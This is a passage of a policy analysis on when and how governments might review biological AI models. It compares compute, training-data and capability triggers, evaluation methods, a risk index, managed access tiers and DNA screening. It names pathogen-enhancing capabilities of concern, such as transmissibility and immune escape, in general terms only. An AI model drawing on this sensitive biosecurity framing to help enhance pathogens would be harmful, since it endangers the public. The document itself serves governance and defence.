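The fullest list of such capabilities comes from Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They started from a May 2024 US policy on risky pathogen research, which listed experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, that call for a risk assessment. For each outcome, they described how an AI model might help bring it about. Nine outcomes cover pathogens and toxins in general. Four more concern pathogens that could cause a human pandemic, and the researchers want evaluators to start with those.

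They chose capabilities over a list of named pathogens. Such a list is easy to follow, but it can't include an organism that nobody has made yet, and biotechnology can give one organism a trait taken from another. They give lower priority to toxins and to pathogens that don't spread from person to person.

The National Academies gave a few examples rather than a full list. Rivera cites two of them: inferring from a pathogen's sequence how harmful or transmissible it is, and reliably generating a new virus that can replicate. A 2026 RAND report covers only changes to viruses. The last column of the table shows the report's five capabilities, as quoted in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026).

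| Capability, in general terms | Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues | Academies' examples | RAND's viral list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier spread | Yes | Yes, as prediction | Yes |
| More severe disease | Yes | Yes, as prediction | No |
| A different range of hosts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Escape from immunity or treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Longer survival in the environment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Increased copying of the virus's genome | No | No | Yes |
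| Producing a complete virus | Known pandemic pathogens | New viruses | No |
| Toxins | Yes, at lower priority | No | No |

Only transmissibility appears in all three columns. The overlap is also weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because much of the research comes from a fairly small group. Pannu co-wrote the paper by Hanke and colleagues and led an expert meeting on hazardous capabilities, the results of which RAND published. Bloomfield and colleagues built their data levels on the same capabilities.

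The wording of the Academies' second capability leaves hard cases open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that researchers used genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in laboratory tests. If any virus counts, a model may already have the capability, depending on how many failed designs "reliably" allows. If only viruses that infect people count, it does not, because no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked. Unlike a scientific committee, a law that imposes a duty has to settle such questions.

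### What a test score leaves out

Rivera considers the Spearman correlation, which compares a model's ranking of variants with a laboratory's, valuable but hard to translate into risk. The formula shows one reason:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of variants. Every variant counts equally, but someone designing a protein cares mostly about the few best ones.

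Suppose that a laboratory has measured 1,000 variants and two models try to rank them. The first puts 999 in the right order but places the best variant last, and its rank correlation is still almost perfect, at 0.994. The second puts the ten best variants in the right places and shuffles the other 990 at random, so its correlation averages about 0.03. A regulator's threshold of 0.5 would catch the first model but not the second, even though only the second identifies the best variant.

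A better statistic would fix that problem, but the experiment would still measure a property rather than the harm itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats predicting a protein's function, improving a protein, designing a gene, producing a whole genome and building a living organism as separate achievements. Even a new organism would probably need several further traits together to cause a pandemic, such as efficient replication in people and the ability to spread between them. A model could score well on one protein without bringing anyone much closer to producing that combination.

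A benchmark also doesn't measure what a person gains from the model. Rivera wants biological tools to be tested with something like the "uplift" studies of chatbots, in which some people attempt a task with the AI and others without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two such studies of language models. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, novices with access to models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, though they made modest gains on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, however, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

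An uplift study of a protein design tool would measure something more useful than ProteinGym does, but it would need recruits, a control group and a safe task. The result would also apply only to people with skills similar to the recruits', since experts might gain a great deal from a tool that novices couldn't install.

### Evaluations of biological models so far

When Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in May 2025, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading AI models, excluded biological foundation models because there were no standardised benchmarks for them. Chatbots are usually tested with banks of questions, which don't work on a model that reads and writes only DNA.

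Evo 2's poor result on human viral proteins comes from its developers' own evaluation, which adapted ProteinGym. A model with a correlation near zero could still succeed on a few important variants, so the result is more convincing alongside Evo 2's failure to generate the excluded viruses.

Both results apply to the model as released. Further training could change them, so an open-weight model that scores low cannot be considered permanently cleared.

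Tests for AI agents are further along. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures how well language-model agents do biological work, including designing DNA fragments and controlling laboratory robots. All the agents tested did better than the median human expert, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. In three laboratory checks, a robot following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The benchmark's developers say that major AI companies already use it before releasing models. The benchmark could support a trigger for agents, but a high score would reflect both the language model's planning and the biological software it used.

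GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that agents can now carry out some protein-design work themselves. A biological model might pass when tested without an agent, then become more useful to a novice when a better agent appeared, even though the model hadn't changed.

### When testing creates a hazard

Halstead's extreme example of a hazardous test is using a tool to design a novel virus and then measuring its virulence. He thinks this would probably be too dangerous and too costly. Stopping at the design would avoid the risk of a laboratory accident, but the tester would be unsure whether the design worked, and someone could still steal the file.

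Testers can avoid this problem by using harmless proxies. A tester picks a safe protein or organism, has the model make the same kind of change to it, and measures the result in the laboratory. If the model succeeds, the tester infers that it might also succeed on the dangerous version. The US government has asked researchers to develop such "peaceful proxy" tests. Hanke and colleagues cite work in which AI tools designed new versions of proteins that were meant to keep their original function, and researchers used safe proxies to check them. The new versions were not active enough when the researchers tested them, so the computer results had overstated what the tools could do.

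A proxy test can overstate or understate how capable a model is with the real hazard. A test with bacterial viruses could make Evo 2, which didn't train on human viruses, look more capable with human viruses than it is. A model trained narrowly on one family of human viruses might do badly on the same test and escape notice. A proxy that more closely resembles the real hazard gives better evidence about it but makes the test less safe.

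Publishing biological evaluations carries its own risk. *ABC-Bench* omits one of its prompts and uses tasks that the public literature already covered. Its developers judged the remaining risk worth taking. Some AI companies keep their biological evaluations secret for similar reasons. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a secure private system for developers to share evaluations with one another and with governments.

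If the test that triggers reporting is secret, a developer can't work out in advance whether it must report. Publishing the test would let developers tune models to stay just below the threshold, and outsiders could learn from the questions what experts fear most. A government laboratory could run a secret test for developers, but this would work only for a handful of models, not for hundreds.

### Where to set the score

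A test can trigger a duty only if someone has decided beforehand what result is too high. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want thresholds fixed before testing, with a specific action attached to each. Their examples come from companies that make language models and don't transfer easily to a protein model. Anthropic's threshold at the time of Claude 3 was a 25 per cent gain in accuracy on a set of weapons-related questions compared with using Google alone. OpenAI described its highest threshold in words. In one version, a model would reach it if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

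The numbers would also need a justification, and GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how much judgement it takes to estimate harm from a test result. The paper sets out a method for doing this and applies it to epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) reviewed the work and gave their own low, middle and high estimates of yearly deaths. GovAI presents the method as a demonstration and says its assumptions need better evidence.

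An official doesn't have to know how many deaths a model might cause to justify asking its developer a few questions. A regulator could therefore require a developer to report when its model beats every openly available one on a relevant proxy test. Hanke and colleagues already treat an advance on existing open models as a reason for closer review. This threshold would rise as open models improve and need no estimate of harm, but it would miss a model that only matched a dangerous one already in circulation.

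### The Global Risk Index

Halstead proposes literature reviews as an alternative to testing. The closest thing so far is the Global Risk Index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) assesses 57 tools. The team began with 1,131, of which 890 came from the literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from targeted searches. It narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then chose the final 57 to cover different tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities across eight categories, from protein engineering to experiment planning.

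The team then scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the scores into an overall rating. According to Hanke and colleagues, the capability score ranges from "very low" to "critical" and depends partly on which properties of a pathogen the tool could help to alter.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
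| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that eight of the 13 tools in the most worrying group (61.5 per cent) were fully open-source. The assessment found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. Developers evidently did not generally restrict access to the more worrying tools.

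The team deliberately looked for advanced tools, so the 23 per cent is not an estimate for the whole field. Hanke and colleagues cite the team's work in support of their view that most biological models pose no substantial risk. The rating also depends on availability as well as capability, so two tools that can do the same things could receive different ratings if only one is open to everyone. That makes sense for an official deciding what to deal with first, but a reporting trigger meant to work before release would need the capability score alone.

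The index could have settled much of the argument about compute, because it provides a set of high-risk models chosen on grounds other than compute, which the 2023 order lacked. But RAND Europe and its partner did not publicly name the 57 tools, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues also note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, so outsiders can't look up how much compute the Red tools took. Withholding the names is reasonable, since publishing them would give a shortlist to anyone with bad intentions. The team could still publish how many tools of each rating fall into broad ranges of training compute. If the ranges were wide enough, this would test the 10^23 threshold without identifying anyone's model.

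### RAND's observatory and scoring tool

A one-off assessment dates quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated system, which it describes in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Automated searches would eventually find new tools, and a language model would read their technical descriptions and suggest which ones experts should review. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments.

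The observatory will also include a calculator where developers can enter a model's characteristics and release plans to get an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. If the calculator can work from planned characteristics, a laboratory could use it before training, and a government could require a report from any developer whose result exceeded a set level. That would cost little, but it would depend on honest answers, and a developer could try different answers until the result fell below that level.

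RAND's 2026 risk-scoring tool is narrower, covering only the use of AI to modify the five viral capabilities in the earlier table. Hanke and colleagues see it as a first version of the partly numerical criteria that reviewers will need. A narrow tool is easier to apply consistently than a general index, but this one can't be used to assess models that design toxins or work with bacteria.

### Delay, cost and disagreement

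Expert review depends on people who know AI, biology and national security, a combination that Hanke and colleagues describe as very scarce. Research on laboratory projects has also found that even experts apply phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" differently, and the problem is worse for a model that doesn't exist yet. Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two people review each case independently, guided by worked examples and an anonymous register of past decisions. The register would show how often reviewers reached different answers on similar models, which nobody can measure today.

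The cost of evaluating capabilities would fall hardest on universities, which build most biological models. A developer can estimate compute in a few minutes with a formula, but a capability evaluation may require specialist staff, a new test for an unusual design and laboratory work to confirm the results. Rivera says researchers will need dedicated funding to develop the tests, and one general test is unlikely to work because the models' inputs and outputs vary so much.

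The most serious weakness of a capability trigger is timing. An evaluation needs a trained model, and a literature review usually needs a published one. By then the developer may have released the weights. Even if the weights are still private, a laboratory that has finished its paper has strong reasons to publish quickly and little money left for safeguards. Filtering the training data, one of the cheaper safeguards, would require training the model again.

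### Intended purpose as an early sign

Many specialised biological tools have a known purpose before anyone writes the code. A group that wants to predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity will say so when it applies for a grant. The model would be small enough that a compute threshold would almost certainly miss it, but the application would show its intended capability months before there was a model to test.

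Under Hanke and colleagues' proposal, a developer would go through a review before training if it could reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if it planned to use data at Biosecurity Data Level 1 or above. In a university, the lead researcher would flag the project and an institutional board would help with the review. Funders could also identify such projects from funding applications, and companies would rely on internal ethics boards. The process would start as voluntary and become compulsory only if it proved workable.

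Reviewers would consider how many capabilities of concern the model was likely to have, how serious they were, how many pathogens they covered and how openly the developer meant to release the model. They would weigh this against the benefits, including whether a safer method could achieve the same benefits. The developer might then agree to filter its data, limit access or make a conditional promise. For example, it could promise to use managed access if tests showed that the model predicted well for viruses outside its training data. As a last resort, the reviewers could advise against building the model.

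A model's purpose is a poor trigger for foundation models, whose developers have no single task in mind. It can also flag models that lack the capability of concern, because research projects often fail and a model designed to predict immune escape may do it poorly. Developers' intentions will nearly always be good, such as making a better vaccine, so a form asking about them would catch nobody. Asking what the model should be able to do would catch the vaccine project, which is the right result if the only consequence is a short review.

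A lead researcher might also decide not to flag a project, as Hanke and colleagues acknowledge, if a review could delay the work or put future funding at risk. A funder that reads every application can correct for this, but it can't do so for privately financed work.

They expect reviews to affect only a small fraction of models. That seems doubtful for the data condition, because a trigger set at Level 1 would catch many ordinary protein models unless it applied only to newly created data. The purpose condition is much narrower and would be more useful.

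### EBRC's recommendation and the replies

In a paper for EBRC, the engineering biology consortium, Rivera urges policymakers to replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would bring together developers, biosecurity experts and officials to define the capabilities and thresholds. The Commerce Department could then require private developers of models with potential capabilities of concern to report more and submit to CAISI testing before release. For federally funded projects, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would define a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research that needs review before the grant and before release.

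The 2024 policy on pathogen research recommended voluntary reviews for some computer models. Rivera's plan would make these reviews compulsory, but the July 2026 policy did not.

Many developers think strict controls are too prescriptive for risks that are small and poorly defined. Rivera partly agrees, and thinks the first step is to define the risks better. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues add that testing a model doesn't assume it is dangerous. Finding that nearly all biological models lacked these capabilities would be extremely useful, and would strengthen the developers' case.

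On its page *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls managed access critical for reducing the risk of misuse, whereas Rivera considers it premature. Both positions depend on being able to identify high-risk tools, so the lack of definitions and tests hinders both.

Hanke and colleagues raise the more damaging objection, that a system centred on testing acts too late. Rivera's plan includes review before a grant, but only for federally funded research. For a private company, the duty would begin when it had a model with "potential" capabilities of concern, so the trigger would depend on the company's own prediction before CAISI tested anything. CAISI could make that prediction easier to check by publishing a list of capabilities, with examples of projects that do and don't count, before the tests are ready.

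## How would different triggers sort the same models?

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP clearly catches three of seven well-known models and probably catches a fourth, AlphaFold 3. It would miss a hypothetical small model trained on restricted pathogen data, which a trigger based on sensitive data would catch. There is too little public information to apply a capability trigger to most of the seven. A 2024 proposal in *Science* combines compute and data, but it would catch none of the seven at its example threshold. A government could learn more by asking every developer for a short declaration and having experts review the few dozen models flagged each year.

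### The 2024 combined proposal

The combined rule comes from Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, an article that *Science* published in August 2024. Several of the same researchers later proposed the Biosecurity Data Levels. They wanted regulators to begin with models that meet either of two conditions:

- **Compute condition:** training used very large computational resources, "for example" more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data.
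- **Data condition:** training used less compute, but on "especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible". The example in the article is new data that link the genetic sequences of viruses to traits with the capacity for pandemic spread.

The 10^26 figure is the 2023 order's general threshold, not its biological one. Evo 2 used more training compute than any other known biological model, but only about 1/44 of that threshold, so the compute condition would catch no known model devoted to biology. This fits the article's prediction that 2024 models would not pose substantial risk when tested. Since 10^26 is only an example, a regulator could use 10^23 instead.

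The wording avoids two problems with the order. It covers structures as well as sequences, so AlphaFold 3's training data would clearly count. It also refers to the quantity of biological data, not its share of the total, so a developer could not escape the rule by adding text. But the article doesn't define "very large" or give the minimum compute needed under the data condition.

### Eight models and four triggers

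The table applies four triggers to the seven models and to a hypothetical model with 100 million parameters that predicts how easily viruses spread. The hypothetical model was trained with about 6 × 10^18 FLOP on new measurements that only approved researchers can obtain.

In the data column, "Level 1 only" means a trigger starting at Biosecurity Data Level 1 (ordinary sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms) would catch the model, but one starting at Level 3 (measured traits of human viruses) would not. The capability column shows whether the developer would have to declare a capability of concern.

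| Model | 10^23 FLOP, as in the 2023 order | Training data | Declared capability | Combined rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Yes | Probably, Level 1 only | Cannot be told from public information | Only if the limit is 10^23 |
| ESM3 98B (full) | Yes | Probably, Level 1 only | Cannot be told from public information | Only if the limit is 10^23 |
| ESM3-open | No | No | Probably not, as released | No |
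| Evo 2 40B | Yes | No | Probably not, as released | Only if the limit is 10^23 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Probably, if structures count | Probably, Level 1 only | Cannot be told from public information | Probably, if the limit is 10^23 |
| RFdiffusion | No | Probably, Level 1 only | Cannot be told from public information | No |
| Galactica | Probably not, as mostly text | Level 1 probably; Level 3 cannot be told from public information | Cannot be told from public information | Only if the limit is 10^23 and its biological data are "very large" |
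| Hypothetical small model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless its compute is too low |

"Probably" in the data column rests on the assumption that developers kept the viral proteins found in public databases unless they reported removing them. The capability column has gaps partly because RAND Europe and its partner withheld the names of the tools in their Global Risk Index. The tools may also fall outside any existing licensing or reporting requirement, as Manlangit and colleagues note, so there may be no official records to fill the gaps.

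### Where the triggers disagree

The hypothetical model is the strongest argument against relying on compute alone. Its training used about 1/17,000 of the threshold, yet its data and purpose are what biosecurity experts worry about most. The 2024 rule is meant to cover such a model, but a regulator that set the minimum compute for the data condition at 10^20 FLOP would miss it. Having no minimum would be safer, since small predictors can be useful.

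Evo 2, by contrast, is far above the compute threshold, but its developers left out the viral data that would set off a data trigger. If the only consequence is a report, catching Evo 2 does little harm, and officials learn what data its developers excluded. The report could also help officials later, because many groups can build on a large open model.

A compute threshold can't separate ESM3-open from ESM3-small, its unfiltered counterpart. A data trigger starting at Level 1 would separate them, but one starting at Level 3 would probably catch neither.

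Compute and sensitive-data triggers give the same result for RFdiffusion unless the data trigger starts at Level 1, but that doesn't show that the model is low-risk. A specialised tool can be very good at its task without much compute or any restricted data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark in which specialised models predicted gene expression better than general-purpose DNA foundation models, although fine-tuning might close the gap. Only a capability trigger would be likely to catch a dangerous future design tool.

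None of the triggers deals well with a model like Galactica, which was trained partly on scientific papers that describe experimental results in words. A regulator would have to decide whether a written description of a measurement counts as measurement data. If it does, nearly every general-purpose language model would meet a data trigger, so it makes more sense to regulate those models separately.

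### A declaration that any developer can complete

No single trigger sorts all eight models well. A government could instead ask the developer of every new biological model to complete a five-question declaration, then send the worrying cases to experts. A developer could usually answer the questions in an hour.

| Question | Answer that raises a flag |
|---|---|
| How much compute did or will training take? | More than 10^23 FLOP on biological data |
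| What data will the model learn from? | Any substantial amount of Level 3 or Level 4 data |
| What should the model be able to do? | Anything on an official list of capabilities of concern |
| Which model, if any, is it based on? | A flagged model, if the new data cover a subject its developer deliberately left out |
| How will the developer release it? | None alone, but experts review flagged models with planned open weights first |

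This form would flag xTrimoPGLM-100B, the full ESM3, Evo 2 and probably AlphaFold 3 because of their compute, and the hypothetical model because of its data and purpose. It probably would not flag ESM3-open or RFdiffusion, but officials would have a record of both. If officials later learned that a certain kind of design tool was dangerous, they could search the declarations for similar tools instead of starting with the literature.

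The developer should file the form before training and update it before release. A laboratory that cannot estimate its compute precisely could choose a range, since only models near 10^23 FLOP need a careful calculation.

Developers would enter some of the same facts into the calculator that RAND is planning, but only to assess their own models. In a declaration, they would report those facts to a government, so the law, or at least the terms of research grants, would have to require it. Declarations would also need spot checks, because a developer could leave out a dataset it would rather not disclose.

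### How much work it would create

The best basis for an estimate is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Its citation counts date from 2 February 2026, so the collection spans about 17 months:

1,196 ÷ 17 × 12 ≈ 844 models a year

This figure could be too high or too low. It includes leading language models and research agents, and it counts some versions of the same model separately. But it leaves out unpublished models, and Epoch AI excluded 165 candidate papers that it could only have read by buying them one by one. About 180 of the 844 would be fine-tuned versions of existing models, whose developers could answer some questions by naming the base model.

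A national government would receive only some of these declarations. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 58 per cent of an earlier set of 59 publications had at least one author in the United States. If that share still held, an American office would receive about 490 declarations a year. The estimates below use all 844, to be cautious.

Nobody knows how many models would raise a flag. The viral database GISAID offers a rough guide, having supplied data for 38 of the 1,009 models with known training datasets, or about 4 per cent. Most of those 38 would not have been trained on Level 3 data, but other models would raise flags for different reasons, so 5 to 10 per cent seems plausible. Starting the flags at Level 1 could raise the share to 25 per cent, because the Protein Data Bank and UniProt together supplied data for up to a quarter of the models.

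The table assumes that an official spends 15 minutes on each declaration, that two experts spend 20 hours each on every flagged model, and that a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year.

| Share flagged | Models for expert review each year | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | about 1,900 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 84 | about 3,600 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 211 | about 8,700 | 5.1 |

Even the highest estimate is small for a government office, although qualified experts are scarce. If each form takes an hour, developers would spend a total of about 844 hours a year on them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have taken 5,000 hours, but the work would have fallen on about 15 large companies.

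### What should follow from a flag

A flag should lead only to a review by an expert, who might clear the model after reading the declaration, ask for more information or recommend a test. Developers would have less reason to hide a model if they knew that most flags ended with a short exchange of emails.

If the review finds a problem, the developer should already know what could happen next. At a workshop held by RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Paris, participants recommended "if–then" thresholds, which tie a measurable sign of danger to a response chosen in advance. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants saw this as a way to act in time even when nobody can calculate the full risk.

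For instance, if a model beat every open model on an agreed proxy test, its developer would have to delay releasing the weights until experts had reviewed the result. If the developer planned to use Level 4 data, it would first have to show that its computers were secure. Someone would still have to choose the tests and scores, but agreeing the rule in advance would limit arguments after the result was known.

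Bloomfield and colleagues would go further and require an independent evaluation of every model their rule covers before its release, regardless of who funded the model. Officials could then limit access to the model, "with a presumption toward openness". Requiring this evaluation is reasonable for a handful of models a year, but requiring it for all 42 to 84 flagged models would overwhelm the few people able to do it, and many of those models would have no suitable test.

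### Managed access according to risk

Limits on access are the main alternative to stopping a release. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, matches the checks on users to a tool's risk and to how much of the tool they receive. It distinguishes access to the full model, including its weights, from access through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model that stays on the host's computers.

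| Risk level | Example | Who can get the full model | Who can use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein interacts with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad foundation model without experimental validation | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model for designing one type of gene-therapy virus, unlikely to work for others | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
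| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new functional data | Identified users with a specific project | Identified users with a reason to need it |

At levels 2 to 4, offering a model through an API lowers the required checks by one level. The host can watch for unusual requests, keep safeguards in place and stop serving a user. None of this is possible once someone has downloaded the weights. An API can also help people who lack the hardware or programming skill to run a model themselves, so managed access doesn't always mean fewer users.

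If users need only an affiliation, an automatic check of their email address and institution may be enough. If they also need a reason for access, the host might hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for publications or other links to science. If they need a specific project, the host would also check grant papers or contact a colleague. Carter and Butchello note that DNA suppliers already do more than this for their riskiest orders, often asking a biosafety officer to sign.

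Two models in the comparison already have tiered access. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's service, and academic and other non-commercial users can now download its weights. EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 through an API and released its small version openly for academic research. The hypothetical model closely resembles the example at level 4, so its developer would share the weights only with users whose projects it had checked.

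Withholding the hypothetical model's weights would do little to limit access if its developer published the code and data. Carter and Butchello say that releasing only the code and data can limit access when training costs too much for most users, but training this model would take about four hours on one H100 and cost around $12. The developer would have to restrict the data too, which is one reason to combine managed access with Biosecurity Data Levels.

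In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier system based on the customer checks banks use against money laundering. They think checks on users are more promising than filters on a model's output, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. The same problem limits what an API host can learn by monitoring requests.

Checks on users can also be unfair. People interviewed for the NTI framework warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The vaccine funder CEPI, which plans managed access for its own AI system, wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get what they need. That would make decisions more consistent, though a fixed list could still exclude a capable researcher with an unusual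 career.

### Who would pay

Rivera, writing for EBRC, argues that managed access would cost too much for most of the academic groups that develop biological tools. They would need servers, software and people to maintain both, probably without extra funding. They also aren't equipped to decide which users to trust.

A rough calculation supports him. At the $2.82 an hour used earlier, renting one H100 for a year costs about $24,700. The compute to train RFdiffusion would cost about $420 at the same price, so hosting it on one chip for a year would cost nearly 60 times as much. A laboratory could spend less by using a cheaper chip or renting one only when requests arrive, but it would still have to pay staff.

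An API also limits what researchers can do. Rivera points out that they often need a model's weights to fine-tune it and its code to connect it to other software. Without these, they may rebuild the model, as others did with OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2. Carter and Butchello reply that some APIs let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and that a platform could give reviewers full access when they need it.

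*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic who serves on promotion committees, adds that universities reward open code and weights but rarely recognise a managed release. A laboratory could therefore pay to control access and get less credit for its work. Many journals and funders also expect open release, though exceptions are possible. *Science*, for example, published a study whose most sensitive data and tools are available only through tiered access run by IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation.

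The two sides are closer on money than they first appear. Carter and Butchello accept that small groups would struggle, and ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting. Rivera thinks current tools don't justify managed access, but he wants the Department of Energy's national laboratories to prepare to host riskier ones. If expert reviews led to managed access for ten models a year, providing one H100 for each would cost about $247,000 a year in total, plus staff, which a government could easily afford but most laboratories could not.

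Some people interviewed for the NTI framework said that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that others might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they disclosed their research interests. An independent, publicly funded host could reduce those worries, as long as it didn't routinely share users' identities with the government.

### Screening DNA orders

A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA doesn't need to know which model produced a design, or whether anyone flagged it. Screening can therefore catch designs from models that are small, undeclared or developed abroad. Halstead recommends making screening mandatory for all virus research, including work paid for by companies and foundations.

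Screening can't replace a review of the models. Rivera cites a study in which several popular screening tools missed more than 10 per cent of the dangerous sequences that researchers had redesigned with AI, although developers later updated the tools. NTI has developed a metadata standard to help suppliers understand what an AI-generated sequence is meant to do.
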